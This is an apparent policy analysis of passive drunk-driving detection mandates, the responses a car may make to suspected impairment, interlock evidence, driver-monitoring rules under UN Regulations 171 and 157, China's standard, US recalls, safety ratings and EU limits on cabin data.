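Camera systems are further behind. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation suggested a mechanical stand-in for the driver that could repeat the required movements exactly. To simulate a drunk driver, its builders would first have to decide how a drunk person's eyes move, which also varies from person to person. Software trained on human faces might also fail to recognize a mechanical head as a driver.

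### Could a rule force the technology to improve?

Supporters of the mandate reply that it should not wait for a finished product. MADD's fact sheet *HALT Drunk Driving Law* (2026) compares the technology with seat belts and airbags, says that it already exists and cites an estimate by the insurers' institute that it would save more than 10,000 lives a year. Consumer Reports' *CR comments to NHTSA on advanced drunk and impaired driving prevention technology* also supports it and predicts a great reduction in drunk driving. The benefits would take time to build up because older cars would remain on the road. A study cited by the Automotive Coalition for Traffic Safety modelled alcohol interlocks in all new vehicles and found that they would prevent about 59,000 deaths over the first 15 years, or roughly 3,900 a year.

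The legal part of the supporters' argument is sound. The *Chrysler* court rejected the idea that NHTSA may require only fully developed devices. A firm date would also give suppliers a market they do not have now. Airbags show how long such a requirement can take. NHTSA adopted its first passive restraint rule in the early 1970s, but federal law did not require airbags in every new car until the 1998 model year.

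Airbags are a weaker comparison on accuracy, because an airbag does nothing on an ordinary trip, while an alcohol detector has to classify every driver. A better precedent is the seat belt interlock, which stopped many 1974 models from starting until the people in the front seats had buckled up. Drivers hated it, and in 1974 Congress barred NHTSA from requiring it. The interlock usually worked as designed, so its history suggests that a detector with frequent false alarms would fare worse.

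Carmakers accept the goal but want the standard to allow some errors. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation told NHTSA that sensors fast and accurate enough to restrict driving did not exist in 2024, and that a standard that allowed no false positives or false negatives might be impossible to meet. It asked the agency to find out how many errors the public would tolerate. Manufacturers have an interest in a lenient rule, since they would face the complaints and recalls, but no sensor is perfect, and a rule that treated each error as a violation would make every car non-compliant.

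The Alliance also argued that the required accuracy should depend on how the car responds. A warning once a year is a minor irritation, while a car that won't move once a year could cost someone a day's pay. That is why the EU can tolerate drowsiness warnings that miss most episodes. However, a warning alone would not satisfy section 24220.

MADD's fact sheet lists companies with alcohol detection systems but gives no error rates for the systems. The Automotive Coalition for Traffic Safety described the accuracy of its directed-breath sensor in road tests as "acceptably high" and said the final design would include minimum requirements, but it did not state any.

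NHTSA asked in 2024 whether accuracy requirements should start at one level and become stricter during a phase-in. That seems the most promising compromise. For a system that can stop a car, a reasonable starting point would be a specificity of 99.99 percent per trip, with a trigger well above 0.08 and a sensitivity of about 90 percent for drivers at 0.15. Later phases could lower the trigger as field data accumulated. Nobody has yet shown that a passive sensor can meet even the starting figures in ordinary cars, but the requirements would give suppliers a clear target.

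## What the car may do when it detects impairment

If a car wrongly flags a sober driver, a dashboard warning is only a nuisance, but stopping on a motorway is dangerous. Section 24220 requires a system that can "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation", but Congress did not define "prevent" or "limit". It left the response for NHTSA to decide, which it has not yet done.

### What "prevent or limit" permits

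The table puts the main responses in order of severity. All of them happen inside the car, with no command from outside.

| Response | What the car does | Does it "prevent or limit"? |
|---|---|---|
| Warning light | Shows a symbol on the dashboard | No |
| Escalating alarm | Adds sounds or vibrations that get stronger until the driver reacts | No |
| Speed limit ("limp-home mode") | Slows to a lower maximum speed and may keep a long gap to the vehicle ahead | Yes, it limits |
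| Refusal to move off | Keeps the engine or the transmission locked | Yes, it prevents |
| Controlled stop | Brakes to a halt in its lane, or first moves to a slower lane or the shoulder | Yes, it prevents the rest of the trip |

A warning alone would not satisfy the statute, because a driver who ignores it can still operate the car as before. Even when a warning persuades a driver to stop, it is the driver who limits the driving, and the definition concerns what the technology can do. NHTSA appears to take the same view, since its 2024 notice mentions warnings "perhaps as a supplement to an intervention approach". Consumer Reports (2024) also told the agency that the technology would restrict the vehicle's operation.

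Warnings may be the right response to kinds of impairment other than drunkenness. NHTSA cites evidence that sounds, visual alerts and a vibrating seat belt can improve a drowsy person's driving, and that staged warnings may work better than a single one. It worries that a drunk driver might ignore a warning or drive more dangerously after it. If the agency wanted to require only warnings for drowsy or distracted drivers, it would have to rely on its general powers instead of section 24220.

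The statute does not say how much a system must limit the car's operation. A maximum speed of 150 km/h would literally count, but a rule that weak would fail the separate requirement that a standard meet the need for safety. MADD has proposed that cars switch on driver assistance features to reduce the risk and severity of crashes, whatever substance the driver has taken. This proposal is also borderline, because cruise control that keeps the car further behind traffic than the driver wants limits its operation, but a lane-departure alert does not.

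### Before the car moves and on the road

NHTSA would rather stop a drunk driver before the trip starts, because this would address the largest number of alcohol-related deaths and because a parked car is no danger to traffic. IIHS (2024) agreed in its comments on the notice, and wants the check to take less time than an average driver needs to close the door, fasten the seat belt, start the car and select a gear.

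A car can keep an impaired driver from driving by locking either the ignition or the transmission. The transmission lock seems better because the driver can still use the heating and lights while arranging another way home. IIHS therefore recommends that cars check for impairment after starting but before moving.

Every response the car can make on the road has drawbacks. If it stops in a live lane, other drivers may hit it, and drunk occupants may get out and walk into traffic. In February 2026 NHTSA told Congress that such stops "may lead to significant unintended consequences", and it is still studying them. IIHS cites research that found that crashes involving disabled vehicles kill more than 500 people a year in the US, including people who had got out of the vehicles.

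By a rough calculation, automatically stopping a car in a live lane would save lives overall only if fewer than about one stop in 11,000 killed someone, even if the detector were always right. In 2020, crashes with a driver at or above 0.08 killed 11,718 people, or about one for every 11,000 of the CDC's 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving. If only 36 percent of alarms were correct, as with the 99.9 percent detector described earlier, the limit would be about one fatal stop in 30,000. The case for stopping is stronger for very drunk drivers, who are much more dangerous than the average impaired driver.

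Moving to the shoulder before stopping would be safer, but it requires a car that can change lanes by itself, which in practice means one with assisted driving. Limiting the car's speed requires less equipment. IIHS expects this to make crashes less severe, though a slow car on a fast road is also a hazard.

IIHS considers an alert the only response to a driver already on the road that NHTSA could call safe without further study, so it suggests that the first alcohol-detection systems only prevent trips from starting. That works for a breath or touch sensor, which measures alcohol before departure, but not for a system that infers impairment from driving. Such a system can't detect impairment until the car is moving, and the statute then requires more than an alert. The choice of response is therefore much harder under the performance limb of section 24220 than under the BAC limb.

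### Ignition interlocks

The best evidence on cars that won't start when the driver is impaired comes from ignition interlocks, which are breath testers wired into the ignition. Most US states set them to block a start above a blood alcohol concentration of 0.02, far below the legal limit for driving, to discourage any drinking before a trip.

According to MADD's *Ignition Interlock Report* (2026), 34 states and Washington, D.C., require anyone convicted of drunk driving, even for the first time, to use an interlock if they want to keep driving. In 2006, only New Mexico did. Orders typically last at least six months. However, 37 states let at least some offenders wait out that period without driving and then get their licence back without ever using the device. MADD also counts 21 states that don't require every offender to show a clean interlock record before getting a regular licence back.

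Interlocks seem to work well while installed. MADD cites a CDC meta-analysis, which pooled the results of earlier studies and found 67 percent fewer repeat offences with interlocks than with licence suspension alone. Suspension is a weak alternative, since MADD also cites an estimate that 75 percent of suspended drivers keep driving. The 67 percent figure may also overstate the effect of interlocks if drivers who chose one were already more determined to stay sober than those who accepted a suspension.

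The benefit of an interlock fades after it is removed. MADD acknowledges that studies have found drivers can relapse, and it wants states to extend the interlock order for anyone who keeps failing tests. The relapses suggest that an interlock blocks drunk driving without ending the habit, which is an argument for building detection permanently into cars. However, convicted drivers, unlike ordinary owners, are also monitored by a court or licensing authority.

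MADD also cites an IIHS finding that laws requiring interlocks for all convicted drunk drivers reduce drunk-driving deaths by 26 percent. Preventing convicted drivers from starting their cars after drinking cannot by itself explain a fall that large. IIHS's *Alcohol-detection systems could prevent more than a fourth of U.S. road fatalities* (2020) estimated that stopping everyone convicted in the previous five years from driving after any drinking would save at most 986 lives a year, about 9 percent of deaths in crashes with a drunk driver. The laws may also deter people who have never been convicted, or deaths may have fallen for other reasons in the states that passed them.

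### The 5.7 million blocked starts

MADD's best-known figure comes from interlock suppliers. Between December 2006 and December 2025, the devices blocked 5,695,274 starts by drivers at or above 0.08, including 336,883 in 2025. MADD's press release, *In-Car Breathalyzers Prevented 5.7 Million Drunk Driving Attempts Since 2006* (2026), rounds the total up to "more than 5.7 million".

The count of blocked starts is good evidence that convicted drivers often try to start their cars after drinking, but it doesn't show how many trips the devices prevented. One person may blow into the device three times in an evening, and if that were typical, the total would represent about 1.9 million intended trips. Some people may have driven another car instead, and others may have only used mouthwash, which can push a breath reading over the legal limit for up to 15 minutes. The count also leaves out people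 who didn't try because they knew they would fail.

Even if every blocked start were a separate trip, the average risk of one death per 11,000 episodes would imply about 500 deaths prevented over 19 years. The true number could be higher because convicted drivers are probably more dangerous than average, but it is still far smaller than the headline suggests.

In 2025, interlocks blocked 2.66 million attempts to start a car at alcohol readings of 0.02 or above. Of those attempts, 87 percent were below 0.08, so a car with a trigger at 0.08 would not have responded to them.

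### Europe's interlock-ready cars

The EU's General Safety Regulation requires new vehicles to have "alcohol interlock installation facilitation", a standard interface for connecting a breath-testing interlock. Cars leave the factory without the interlock itself, so they start normally for a drunk driver unless a workshop has connected one.

The value of the EU approach depends on how many courts and employers order interlocks. It would not satisfy section 24220 because it detects nothing. Adding an interlock would not help, because the section requires a passive system and interlocks are not passive. The EU approach does avoid false alarms for drivers without an interlock.

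### The estimate of 10,000 lives a year

Supporters of the American mandate rely on an IIHS estimate that universal alcohol detection would save more than 10,000 lives a year. The original study is by Farmer (2021), in *Potential lives saved by in-vehicle alcohol detection systems*. Farmer took US fatal crashes from 2015 to 2018 and grouped them by the BAC and age of the driver who had drunk the most. For each group, published research gives a relative risk (RR), which is how many times likelier such a driver is to die in a crash than a sober driver of the same age. The share of deaths that sobriety would have prevented is then:

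$$1 - \frac{1}{RR}$$

At a BAC of 0.09, drivers aged 35 and over are 16 times as likely to die as sober ones, so sobriety would have prevented about 94 percent of their deaths. Drivers aged 16 to 21 are 60 times as likely to die, so it would have prevented about 98 percent of theirs. The method allows for crashes that would have happened anyway. Keeping drivers below 0.08 instead of at zero saves fewer lives because some extra risk remains. Farmer estimated that it would save 9,409 lives a year.

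IIHS repeated the calculation with crashes from 2018 to 2021, when drunk-driving deaths were higher, and got 10,158 deaths, or 88 percent of those in crashes with a driver at or above 0.08. The 2024 death toll was close to the average for those years, so they are still a reasonable base.

The estimate assumes that the technology keeps every driver who would be at or above 0.08 below that level, and that nobody borrows an older car or gets a sober friend to press the button. If detectors caught 90 percent of these drivers and a fifth of those caught drove anyway, the estimate would fall to about 7,300. Farmer's model may also understate the saving, because it assumes the same people still drive with less alcohol in their blood, whereas a blocked car might keep them off the road altogether.

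IIHS also estimated that keeping drivers below a blood alcohol concentration of 0.15 would save 7,020 lives a year, 69 percent of the saving at 0.08, and that keeping them below 0.10 would save 9,243. Both estimates support NHTSA's idea of starting with a high threshold.

The delay matters more than the threshold, because only new cars would have the system. IIHS based its estimate of lives saved on the share of deaths that involve drivers of newer vehicles.

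| Time since all new cars had to have the system | Lives saved per year |
|---|---|
| 3 years | 1,071 |
| 6 years | 2,382 |
| 9 years | 3,524 |
| 12 years | 4,632 |
| When every car has it | 10,158 |

If the number of lives saved each year grew steadily between these points, the first 12 years would save about 28,000 lives, an average of 2,300 a year. Growth could be slower if heavy drinkers kept their old cars. The savings would also be delayed because the law gives manufacturers two to three years to comply after a final rule (Zuby, 2023, *The ultimate solution to impaired driving is in reach*, IIHS). If NHTSA issued that rule at the end of 2028 and allowed three years, the number of lives saved each year would pass 1,000 in about 2034 and 4,600 in about 2043.

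Advocates have described the estimate less carefully than IIHS, which wrote that 10,158 lives "could be saved". MADD (2024) told NHTSA that these lives "will be saved" each year once the technology is fully implemented. This drops the uncertainty but gets the timing right. In its 2023 summary of the provision, MADD promised that more than 10,100 lives a year would be saved "when all new cars" have the technology. On the IIHS figures, about a tenth as many would be saved three years after that point.

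### Emergencies and false alarms

The severe responses save the most lives, but they do the most harm when driving is the safer choice. The table shows how each response works in three cases. The driver has been drinking in the first two and is sober in the third.

| Response | Fleeing a wildfire or an attacker | Passenger has a heart attack 100 km from a hospital | False alarm at −20°C |
|---|---|---|---|
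| Warning light | The car drives normally | The car drives normally | The car drives normally |
| Escalating alarm | The noise may distract a frightened driver | The noise may distract the driver for an hour | The noise may last the whole trip |
| Speed limit of 40 km/h | Enough to escape someone on foot, perhaps not a fast fire or another car | The trip takes 2.5 hours instead of one | The driver reaches shelter slowly |
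| Refusal to move off | The driver is trapped unless there is an override or another way out | They must wait for an ambulance | The driver is stranded, but warm if the power stays on |
| Controlled stop | The car may stop in the path of the danger | They are stranded on the road, further from help | The driver is stranded in the cold and other cars may hit them |

IIHS thinks such emergencies are rare. In the federal data it reviewed, deaths in and around vehicles outside traffic averaged 483 a year from 2008 to 2011. At most 38 a year could have involved a drinker who needed to drive away from a fire, and IIHS doubted that any did. Another 20 people died of hypothermia. IIHS also noted that stranded people can call a friend, a taxi or roadside assistance.

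These data can't settle the question, because they come from years when nearly every car would start for a drunk driver. They also don't include people who drove away from a fire and survived. A phone is little help against an attacker, or in a valley with no signal. IIHS suggested that NHTSA could require cars to have their own way of calling for help, which would be useful mainly in medical emergencies and cold weather.

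IIHS sensibly proposed that an override is legitimate when the emergency threatens more harm than the drunk trip would. This test is easy to meet, because drunk trips cause roughly one death per 11,000 trips on average. Even if a very drunk driver were ten times as dangerous, the risk would be about one death per 1,100 trips, so someone with a 1 percent chance of dying in a fire should clearly drive. The main difficulty is that a car cannot tell a real emergency from a drunk person's bad excuse.

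### Overrides, retests and appeals

NHTSA asked in its notice whether cars should have an emergency override, whether to limit a car's speed while the override is in use, and how to stop people from using it routinely. The definition in section 24220 does not mention overrides but probably permits them, because it covers systems that "can" prevent driving, and a system that normally keeps the car from moving can do so even if it has an override.

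An override has to work at once, since a driver fleeing an attacker has no time to answer questions or call an operator. Any deterrent against abuse has to come afterwards. IIHS suggested that the car record when and where the driver used the override, so that people who cheat and cause harm could be held responsible. Using that record this way conflicts with MADD's position that police should not use data from the systems. The override could instead work once and then need a dealer to reset it, though that would leave the driver without one in a second emergency.

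A speed limit during the override would reduce the harm from abuse, but 40 km/h is too slow for some of the emergencies in the table. A higher limit, perhaps 80 km/h, would be a better compromise.

Retests are the simplest remedy for a false alarm. IIHS supports them if the rule limits their number and spaces them out enough for a temporary cause to clear. Mouthwash takes about 15 minutes to clear, so three tries in the first three minutes could all fail. Retests cannot replace an override because a driver in an emergency cannot wait that long, even if the wait is tolerable in a heated car.

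NHTSA also raised the idea of temporarily shutting the car down after two failed attempts, to discourage a drunk owner from getting a sober person to start it and then taking the wheel. But the lockout could strand a sober passenger who had offered to drive everyone home. A camera that checked who was in the driver's seat would address the swap more directly.

Retests also don't help a driver whom the sensor misreads every time. A convicted driver with a faulty interlock can go to the authority that ordered it, but no official decides to block an ordinary owner's car, so there is nobody to hear an appeal. NHTSA's questions about blocked starts cover overrides and retests but not appeals. The closest substitute would be a different kind of test that the driver could choose to take, such as blowing into a tube. The word "passively" applies to how the car detects alcohol, so it should not rule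 out a voluntary test to correct a mistake. The manufacturer would also need a duty to quickly repair or recalibrate a system that repeatedly blocks a driver by mistake.

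## Driver monitoring as a condition of assisted driving and a factor in safety ratings

Driver monitoring can be required or encouraged in three ways. Legislators can require it in every new car, as the EU does with drowsiness and distraction warnings and as Congress ordered for impaired driving. Regulators can make it a condition of selling a particular feature, such as assisted driving. Rating bodies can give better scores to cars that have it, while leaving it optional.

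Monitoring errors do much less harm when monitoring is only a condition of using assisted driving. If the system wrongly detects that the driver isn't watching the road, the driver loses the assistance but can still drive the car. Regulators can therefore require closer monitoring during assisted driving than they could on every trip, and in some respects they have.

### Hands and eyes under UN Regulation 171

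UN Regulation 171, which covers assisted driving systems, took effect on 22 September 2024. It doesn't require any country to put such systems in its cars, but manufacturers must meet its terms to have a system approved under it. The introduction to the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) warns that the better the assistance works, the more drivers trust it and the less they supervise it.

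The car must check the driver's hands and eyes. The hands count as disengaged when they are off the steering wheel, and the eyes when they are off every area relevant to driving at that moment. The manufacturer defines those areas for the approval authority but can't include the dashboard. The system must use eye gaze, but may use head position instead if it can't detect the eyes.

This covers more than the EU's distraction warning, since a driver who turns round to the back seat is visually disengaged under Regulation 171.

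Assistance is off each time the driver starts the car. It can begin only if the driver is seated with the belt fastened and the system can monitor them. Above 10 km/h, the latest times for each response are as follows.

| Time since the driver disengaged | Eyes off the road | Hands off the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Visual request to look up, normally with a sound or vibration | Visual request to hold the wheel |
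| 8 seconds | Stronger request, always with a sound or vibration | |
| 13 seconds | Instruction to take control at once | |
| 15 seconds | | Request repeated with a sound or vibration |
| 18 seconds | Car begins a safe stop | |
| 25 seconds | | Car begins a safe stop |

Each time limit for hands off the wheel can be five seconds longer if the system can confirm that the driver is still watching the road. Manufacturers may also design the system to act sooner or skip stages.

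At 130 km/h, a car covers about 180 metres before the first request to look up and 650 metres before it begins to stop. The five-second limit is looser than the 3.5 seconds that the EU allows an unassisted driver to look down at 50 km/h or more, and the extra time is hard to justify on safety grounds. An assisted car keeps steering and braking during the glance, but UNECE states that these systems are not designed to handle every situation, and a driver who is looking away cannot see what the system has missed.

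Regulation 171 covers repeated glances away, which the EU's distraction rule does not yet address. A driver must return their gaze for at least 200 milliseconds to count as attentive again, and the manufacturer needs a strategy for drivers who keep glancing away, such as requiring a longer look at the road. The regulation does not specify how many glances are too many, so its strictness on this point depends on the manufacturer and the authority that reviews the manufacturer's documents.

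If the driver ignores the warnings, the car must come to a safe stop. On a motorway, a system that can propose or start lane changes must also be able to move towards a slower or emergency lane when that is possible and safe. Such stops are easier to accept in assisted driving than for suspected drunk drivers, because a driver the system has misjudged has many seconds of warnings in which to take control.

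The lockout requirement is weaker. Manufacturers must keep a driver from reactivating the system after prolonged inattention, "at least" when it has led to more than one of these emergency responses. At the legal minimum, a driver could read messages for 12 seconds at a time, look up at each alert and never lose the feature. The lockout lasts until the driver next restarts the car, so a driver who let the car begin two emergency stops could clear it by switching the engine off and on.

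Checks on hands and eyes also reveal little about the driver's mental state. UNECE acknowledges that monitoring systems cannot directly assess cognitive disengagement. The closest requirement in the regulation is to check for disengagement, for example by looking for drowsiness, when the driver has made no input for a long time. The regulation includes no test for alcohol, and a driver with a blood alcohol concentration of 0.15 who holds the wheel and looks ahead passes the hands and eyes checks.

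Head position might be enough for the system to monitor a sober driver with a prosthetic eye, but if it isn't, the driver won't be able to use assisted driving. That is unfair, though far less serious than a car that won't move.

### Taking the hands off

The original Regulation 171 left its rules for hands-off driving blank, and an amendment filled them in. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), a summary of the proposal, the amendment allows systems to skip the hands-on requests and to start manoeuvres themselves. It became binding on 26 September 2025, according to a United Nations notice (2025).

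BMW's use of the regulation shows why manufacturers want such approvals. In *Smart, safe, symbiotic*, BMW Group describes an iX3 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways at up to 130 km/h, provided they stay attentive. BMW had sold an earlier version in Germany under a limited exemption, and the new approval lets it offer the feature across Europe. Drivers can confirm a lane change by glancing in the wing mirror. The same kind of monitoring that guards against inattention therefore also serves as a control, which gives BMW a commercial reason to make it work well.

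The further amendments have met resistance. In January 2026 a WP.29 working party approved another series for Regulation 171. According to excerpts in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026), Norway welcomed the improved driver monitoring but feared that the extra freedom would bring assisted driving too close to automated driving. China asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the drafting group answered that each series added new uses and did not correct safety defects. This explains the frequent amendments, but the answer included no evidence of safety, and the working party's chair said it would welcome safety data from all delegations. WP.29's member countries adopted the series in June, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026).

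The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a Brussels-based research and campaign group, objects to this whole approach. In *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), it argues that people pay less attention as a system becomes more capable, yet remain fully responsible for stepping in when it fails. It also points out that eye tracking cannot detect whether someone looking at the road is paying attention to it.

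This objection is sound, but it also applies to monitoring the hands, because a person can hold a steering wheel and daydream. Gaze is probably the better sign of attention. However, a hands-off driver takes longer to steer because they must first reach for the wheel. The case for hands-off driving therefore depends on whether better monitoring of the eyes makes up for that delay, and the working party's discussion produced no data on this.

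A later proposal would extend hands-off driving to "highway-like" roads, again at up to 130 km/h. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) describes these as roads with at least two lanes, a speed limit of at least 80 km/h, a physical barrier between opposing traffic and no level crossings or junctions. The car would have to verify those features for at least 500 metres or 30 seconds before it stopped prompting the driver to hold the wheel, and resume the prompts at least seven seconds before such a road ended. The working party sent the proposal for a vote in November 2026.

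### What a regulator learned from Tesla

The Netherlands has gone furthest in relying on driver monitoring. On 10 April 2026 its vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's FSD Supervised, an assisted driving system that also works on city streets. In its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, RDW attributes much of the system's safety to "continuous and strict monitoring of the driver", which it considers enough to make the system at least as safe as other driver assistance.

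RDW tested the system for more than 18 months, with over 1,000 test runs and more than 3,000 hours on tracks and public roads. It also used data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving in Europe. For now, Tesla must report every month instead of every year.

By about June 2026, nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had covered some 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents", or only about 600 kilometres per car. Dutch roads see roughly five deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres, so an average fleet would be expected to have about a tenth of a death over the same distance. The record is therefore consistent with a safe system, but also with one several times as deadly as ordinary driving. RDW's test programme is better evidence, although RDW treats some of the details as commercially sensitive.

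The approval applies only in the Netherlands until other countries accept it. Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), was assessing it in June, paying particular attention to Finnish conditions.

### Availability under UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car does the driving and the driver may attend to something else but must be able to take over. The monitor therefore has to check that someone awake is in the seat, which is different from the check Regulation 171 requires.

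The first version took effect in January 2021 and limited the system to 60 km/h and to roads that had a barrier between directions and no pedestrians or cyclists. The revised version, United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), raised the speed limit to 130 km/h from January 2023.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) treats the driver as unavailable unless at least two separate signs have shown otherwise in the past 30 seconds. Examples of such signs are blinking, a deliberate movement of the head or body, and use of a control that only the driver can reach. Consider a driver who falls asleep immediately after giving both signs, in a car that takes the maximum time at every stage:

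1. After 30 seconds the car gives a distinctive warning.
2. After 45 seconds it issues a transition demand, which is an instruction to take back control.
3. After 49 seconds it escalates the demand and adds a vibration.
4. From 55 seconds it can begin a minimum risk manoeuvre, an automatic procedure that normally ends with the car at a standstill and its hazard lights on.

At 130 km/h the car would have travelled about two kilometres by then. This would be reckless in assisted driving, but here the car is supposed to handle the traffic throughout. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt, the car skips the earlier warning and issues the transition demand.

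A driver woken by the alarm might grab the wheel before they are ready. Under the regulation, a hand on the wheel therefore ends the takeover demand only if the system also confirms that the driver is attentive, for example because they are looking mainly at the road ahead or at the mirrors. The driver can still override the system by steering, braking or accelerating, but the steering force required depends on how attentive they seem.

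The choice of signs helps people whose faces a camera cannot read reliably. Someone with a facial palsy who cannot blink normally could still show availability by moving their head and touching a control. But a drunk driver also blinks and moves, so they could pass the test just as easily for an hour and then receive control of the car at motorway speed.

### China's mandatory standard

China has gone from a recommended standard for attention monitors to a compulsory one for assisted driving, GB 47955-2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The industry ministry announced the compulsory standard on 2 July 2026 (Li, 2026, *National Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems Released*).

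The ministry published a draft in September 2025 and took comments until 15 November, according to SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards. In the China Daily report *Draft standards for driver assistance tech a milestone*, Li (2025) described the draft's clear requirements on driver monitoring and operating conditions as its highlight. The version submitted for approval in April 2026 covers cars, trucks and buses, according to Gasgoo's *Draft for approval of mandatory national standard for safety requirements*. This version sorts systems into three tiers, starting with basic single-lane assistance, and sets a common framework for their design, testing and approval.

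MLex's *China mandates safety rules for driver-assist systems as adoption hits 70%* describes China's requirements as stricter than international ones. China's delegate had told the UN working party that the country was following Regulation 171 closely while writing its own standard, so any differences are probably deliberate.

The number of cars the standard covers may matter as much as how strict it is. *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles* (2026), from the trade publication Gasgoo, reports that 70 percent of new passenger cars sold in China in 2026 had combined assistance. Making driver monitoring a condition of such a common feature comes close to requiring it in every new car. But the rule gives manufacturers no reason to monitor drivers who have switched the assistance off.

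### Recalls instead of conditions in the United States

No federal standard tells American manufacturers how an assisted driving system must monitor the driver. NHTSA relies instead on defect investigations and recalls.

The largest case began in August 2021, when NHTSA started investigating Tesla's Autopilot after a series of crashes into stationary emergency vehicles. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States. According to the recall notice, the controls on Autopilot's steering feature might not be prominent or extensive enough to prevent misuse. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but issued a software update that added more prominent alerts and extra checks, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to show that they were paying attention.

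In April 2024 NHTSA closed the investigation and opened another into whether the recall had worked. The agency had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot seemed to play a part. It was concerned about crashes in cars that already had the update, and about the design of the remedy, because owners had to opt in to part of it and could easily reverse it.

Ford's BlueCruise allows hands-off driving on mapped highways and uses a camera to check the driver's eyes. In April 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into both the system's driving and its driver monitoring after two fatal crashes, in Texas and Pennsylvania, in which Ford Mustang Mach-E cars struck stationary vehicles at night. In January 2025, the agency moved the case, which covers about 129,000 cars, to an engineering analysis, the stage that precedes a recall request.

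The American method has advantages. ETSC, a critic of assisted driving, compares Europe unfavourably with the United States because American manufacturers must report crashes involving these systems to NHTSA. The EU has no central agency that collects such reports and investigates the crashes. A defect case can also address actual misuse that a test engineer may not foresee.

The weakness of case-by-case enforcement is that it sets no general rule. Tesla's remedy binds only Tesla, and a competitor with slower alerts can keep selling its cars until their crashes attract regulators' attention. Regulation 171's five-second limit may be too generous, but every manufacturer knows it before production starts.

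### What the ratings reward

Euro NCAP, the European rating programme, began giving credit for driver monitoring in 2020. From 2023 it favoured systems that observe the driver directly, which in practice means a camera. Its 2026 protocols place monitoring in a "safe driving" part of the rating, alongside parts for crash avoidance, crash survival and post-crash rescue.

For distraction, Euro NCAP checks whether the system responds to a single glance away of about three seconds, and to shorter glances that add up to 10 seconds within half a minute. For drowsiness, it checks whether the system detects general tiredness, microsleeps and sleep, so the camera has to track the driver's eyelids. The 2026 protocols add signs of impairment from alcohol or drugs.

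Safety ratings also reward cars that act on what the camera detects. A car can earn credit for making its collision warnings more sensitive when the driver is distracted, and for bringing itself to a controlled stop when the driver stops responding. This is a sensible way to use uncertain evidence. An earlier collision warning does little harm to an alert driver, and the car stops itself only if the driver fails to react, which is easier to establish than drunkenness.

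In the United States, IIHS rates the safeguards on assisted driving. It looks at whether a system monitors both gaze and hands, how quickly its alerts escalate, and whether it slows the car and locks out a driver who doesn't respond. Regulation 171 covers similar subjects. In the first ratings, in March 2024, none of the 14 systems scored "good". The Lexus LS system was "acceptable", those in the GMC Sierra and Nissan Ariya were "marginal", and the other 11, including systems from Tesla and Ford, were "poor". The results are fair evidence of what manufacturers offered when no rule or rating called for more.

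IIHS's plan to include features that address impaired driving in its TOP SAFETY PICK+ award by 2030 would be broader because it would cover every trip, not only assisted ones. NHTSA's idea for its New Car Assessment Program is more modest, since the agency could list vehicles with the technology without changing their star ratings. A list limited to cars that can passively measure a BAC of 0.08 would have been empty in February 2026, but including weaker systems would imply that the agency endorses them.

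### Ratings against mandates

Euro NCAP was rewarding cameras that directly monitor drivers for distraction in 2023, a year before the EU's distraction rule applied to new vehicle types and three years before it applied to every new car. But the EU had put distraction warnings into law in 2019, so manufacturers installing cameras in 2023 were also preparing for a known deadline. The timing alone can't separate the influence of the ratings from that of the law.

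Alcohol detection shows more clearly how ratings affect suppliers, because no mandate for it has taken effect yet. Seeing Machines presented its alcohol detection as meeting Euro NCAP's requirements, so the rating seems to have influenced at least one supplier before the regulator had acted on the statute.

The comparison makes ratings look somewhat better than they should, since Euro NCAP asked for much less. It can give points for a camera that notices signs of impairment and prompts a mild response, while section 24220 requires an accurate system that can prevent or limit driving. A rating body can also start with what suppliers can build and tighten its criteria every few years, without having to defend each step in court.

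A safety rating can't influence a manufacturer that accepts a lower score or a buyer who ignores it. This is only a moderate problem for distraction detection, because most drivers glance at their phones and many would tolerate a warning. It is a serious problem for alcohol detection, because the people who most need a car that detects drinking have the most reason to choose one that doesn't. Ratings look like the faster way to get impairment detection into some production models, where its error rates can be measured on the road, but only a mandate would put it in the cars that heavy drinkers buy.

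## What cabin data may be recorded, kept and shared

A mandate puts sensors in the cars of people who would not have chosen them, and those people have reason to ask where the data goes. The EU has a strict data rule for its two warnings. Section 24220 has no data rule, and each American law that does apply covers only part of the problem.

### The closed loop

Article 6(3) of the European Union's General Safety Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), prohibits drowsiness and distraction warning systems from continuously recording or retaining any data beyond what their purpose requires "within the closed-loop system". Third parties may not access the data at any time, and the systems must delete it immediately after processing.

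Article 3 defines 26 terms, but "closed-loop system" is not one of them. The phrase most naturally means that the data stay inside the car and are used only for the warning. "After processing" is vaguer, because a system that compares a driver's steering with their earlier steering may need to process data for the whole trip.

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, "third parties" also excludes the controller, the company that decides how and why to use the data. A manufacturer could therefore argue that sending the data to its own servers does not share them with a third party, but the closed-loop requirement and the duty to delete the data rule out such transfers.

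Consider one picture from a distraction camera that takes 30 a second:

1. The sensor writes the image into the car's working memory. It may show passengers as well as the driver. A breach could occur here if another program copied the image and saved it.
2. Software finds the eyes and calculates a gaze vector, a few numbers that give the direction of the driver's gaze. The warning no longer needs the image, so keeping it would be a breach.
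3. Software checks whether the driver is looking at Area 3, the low part of the cabin, and if so adds a thirtieth of a second to a timer. It no longer needs the vector either, and a file of past vectors would be a breach.
4. After 105 such pictures in a row, or 3.5 seconds, a car travelling at 50 km/h or more warns the driver. Storing the time and place of the warning, or sending them to a server, would be a breach.
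5. The driver looks up and the timer returns to zero. A diagnostic copy of the memory, made after a software crash, could still preserve anything from the earlier steps.

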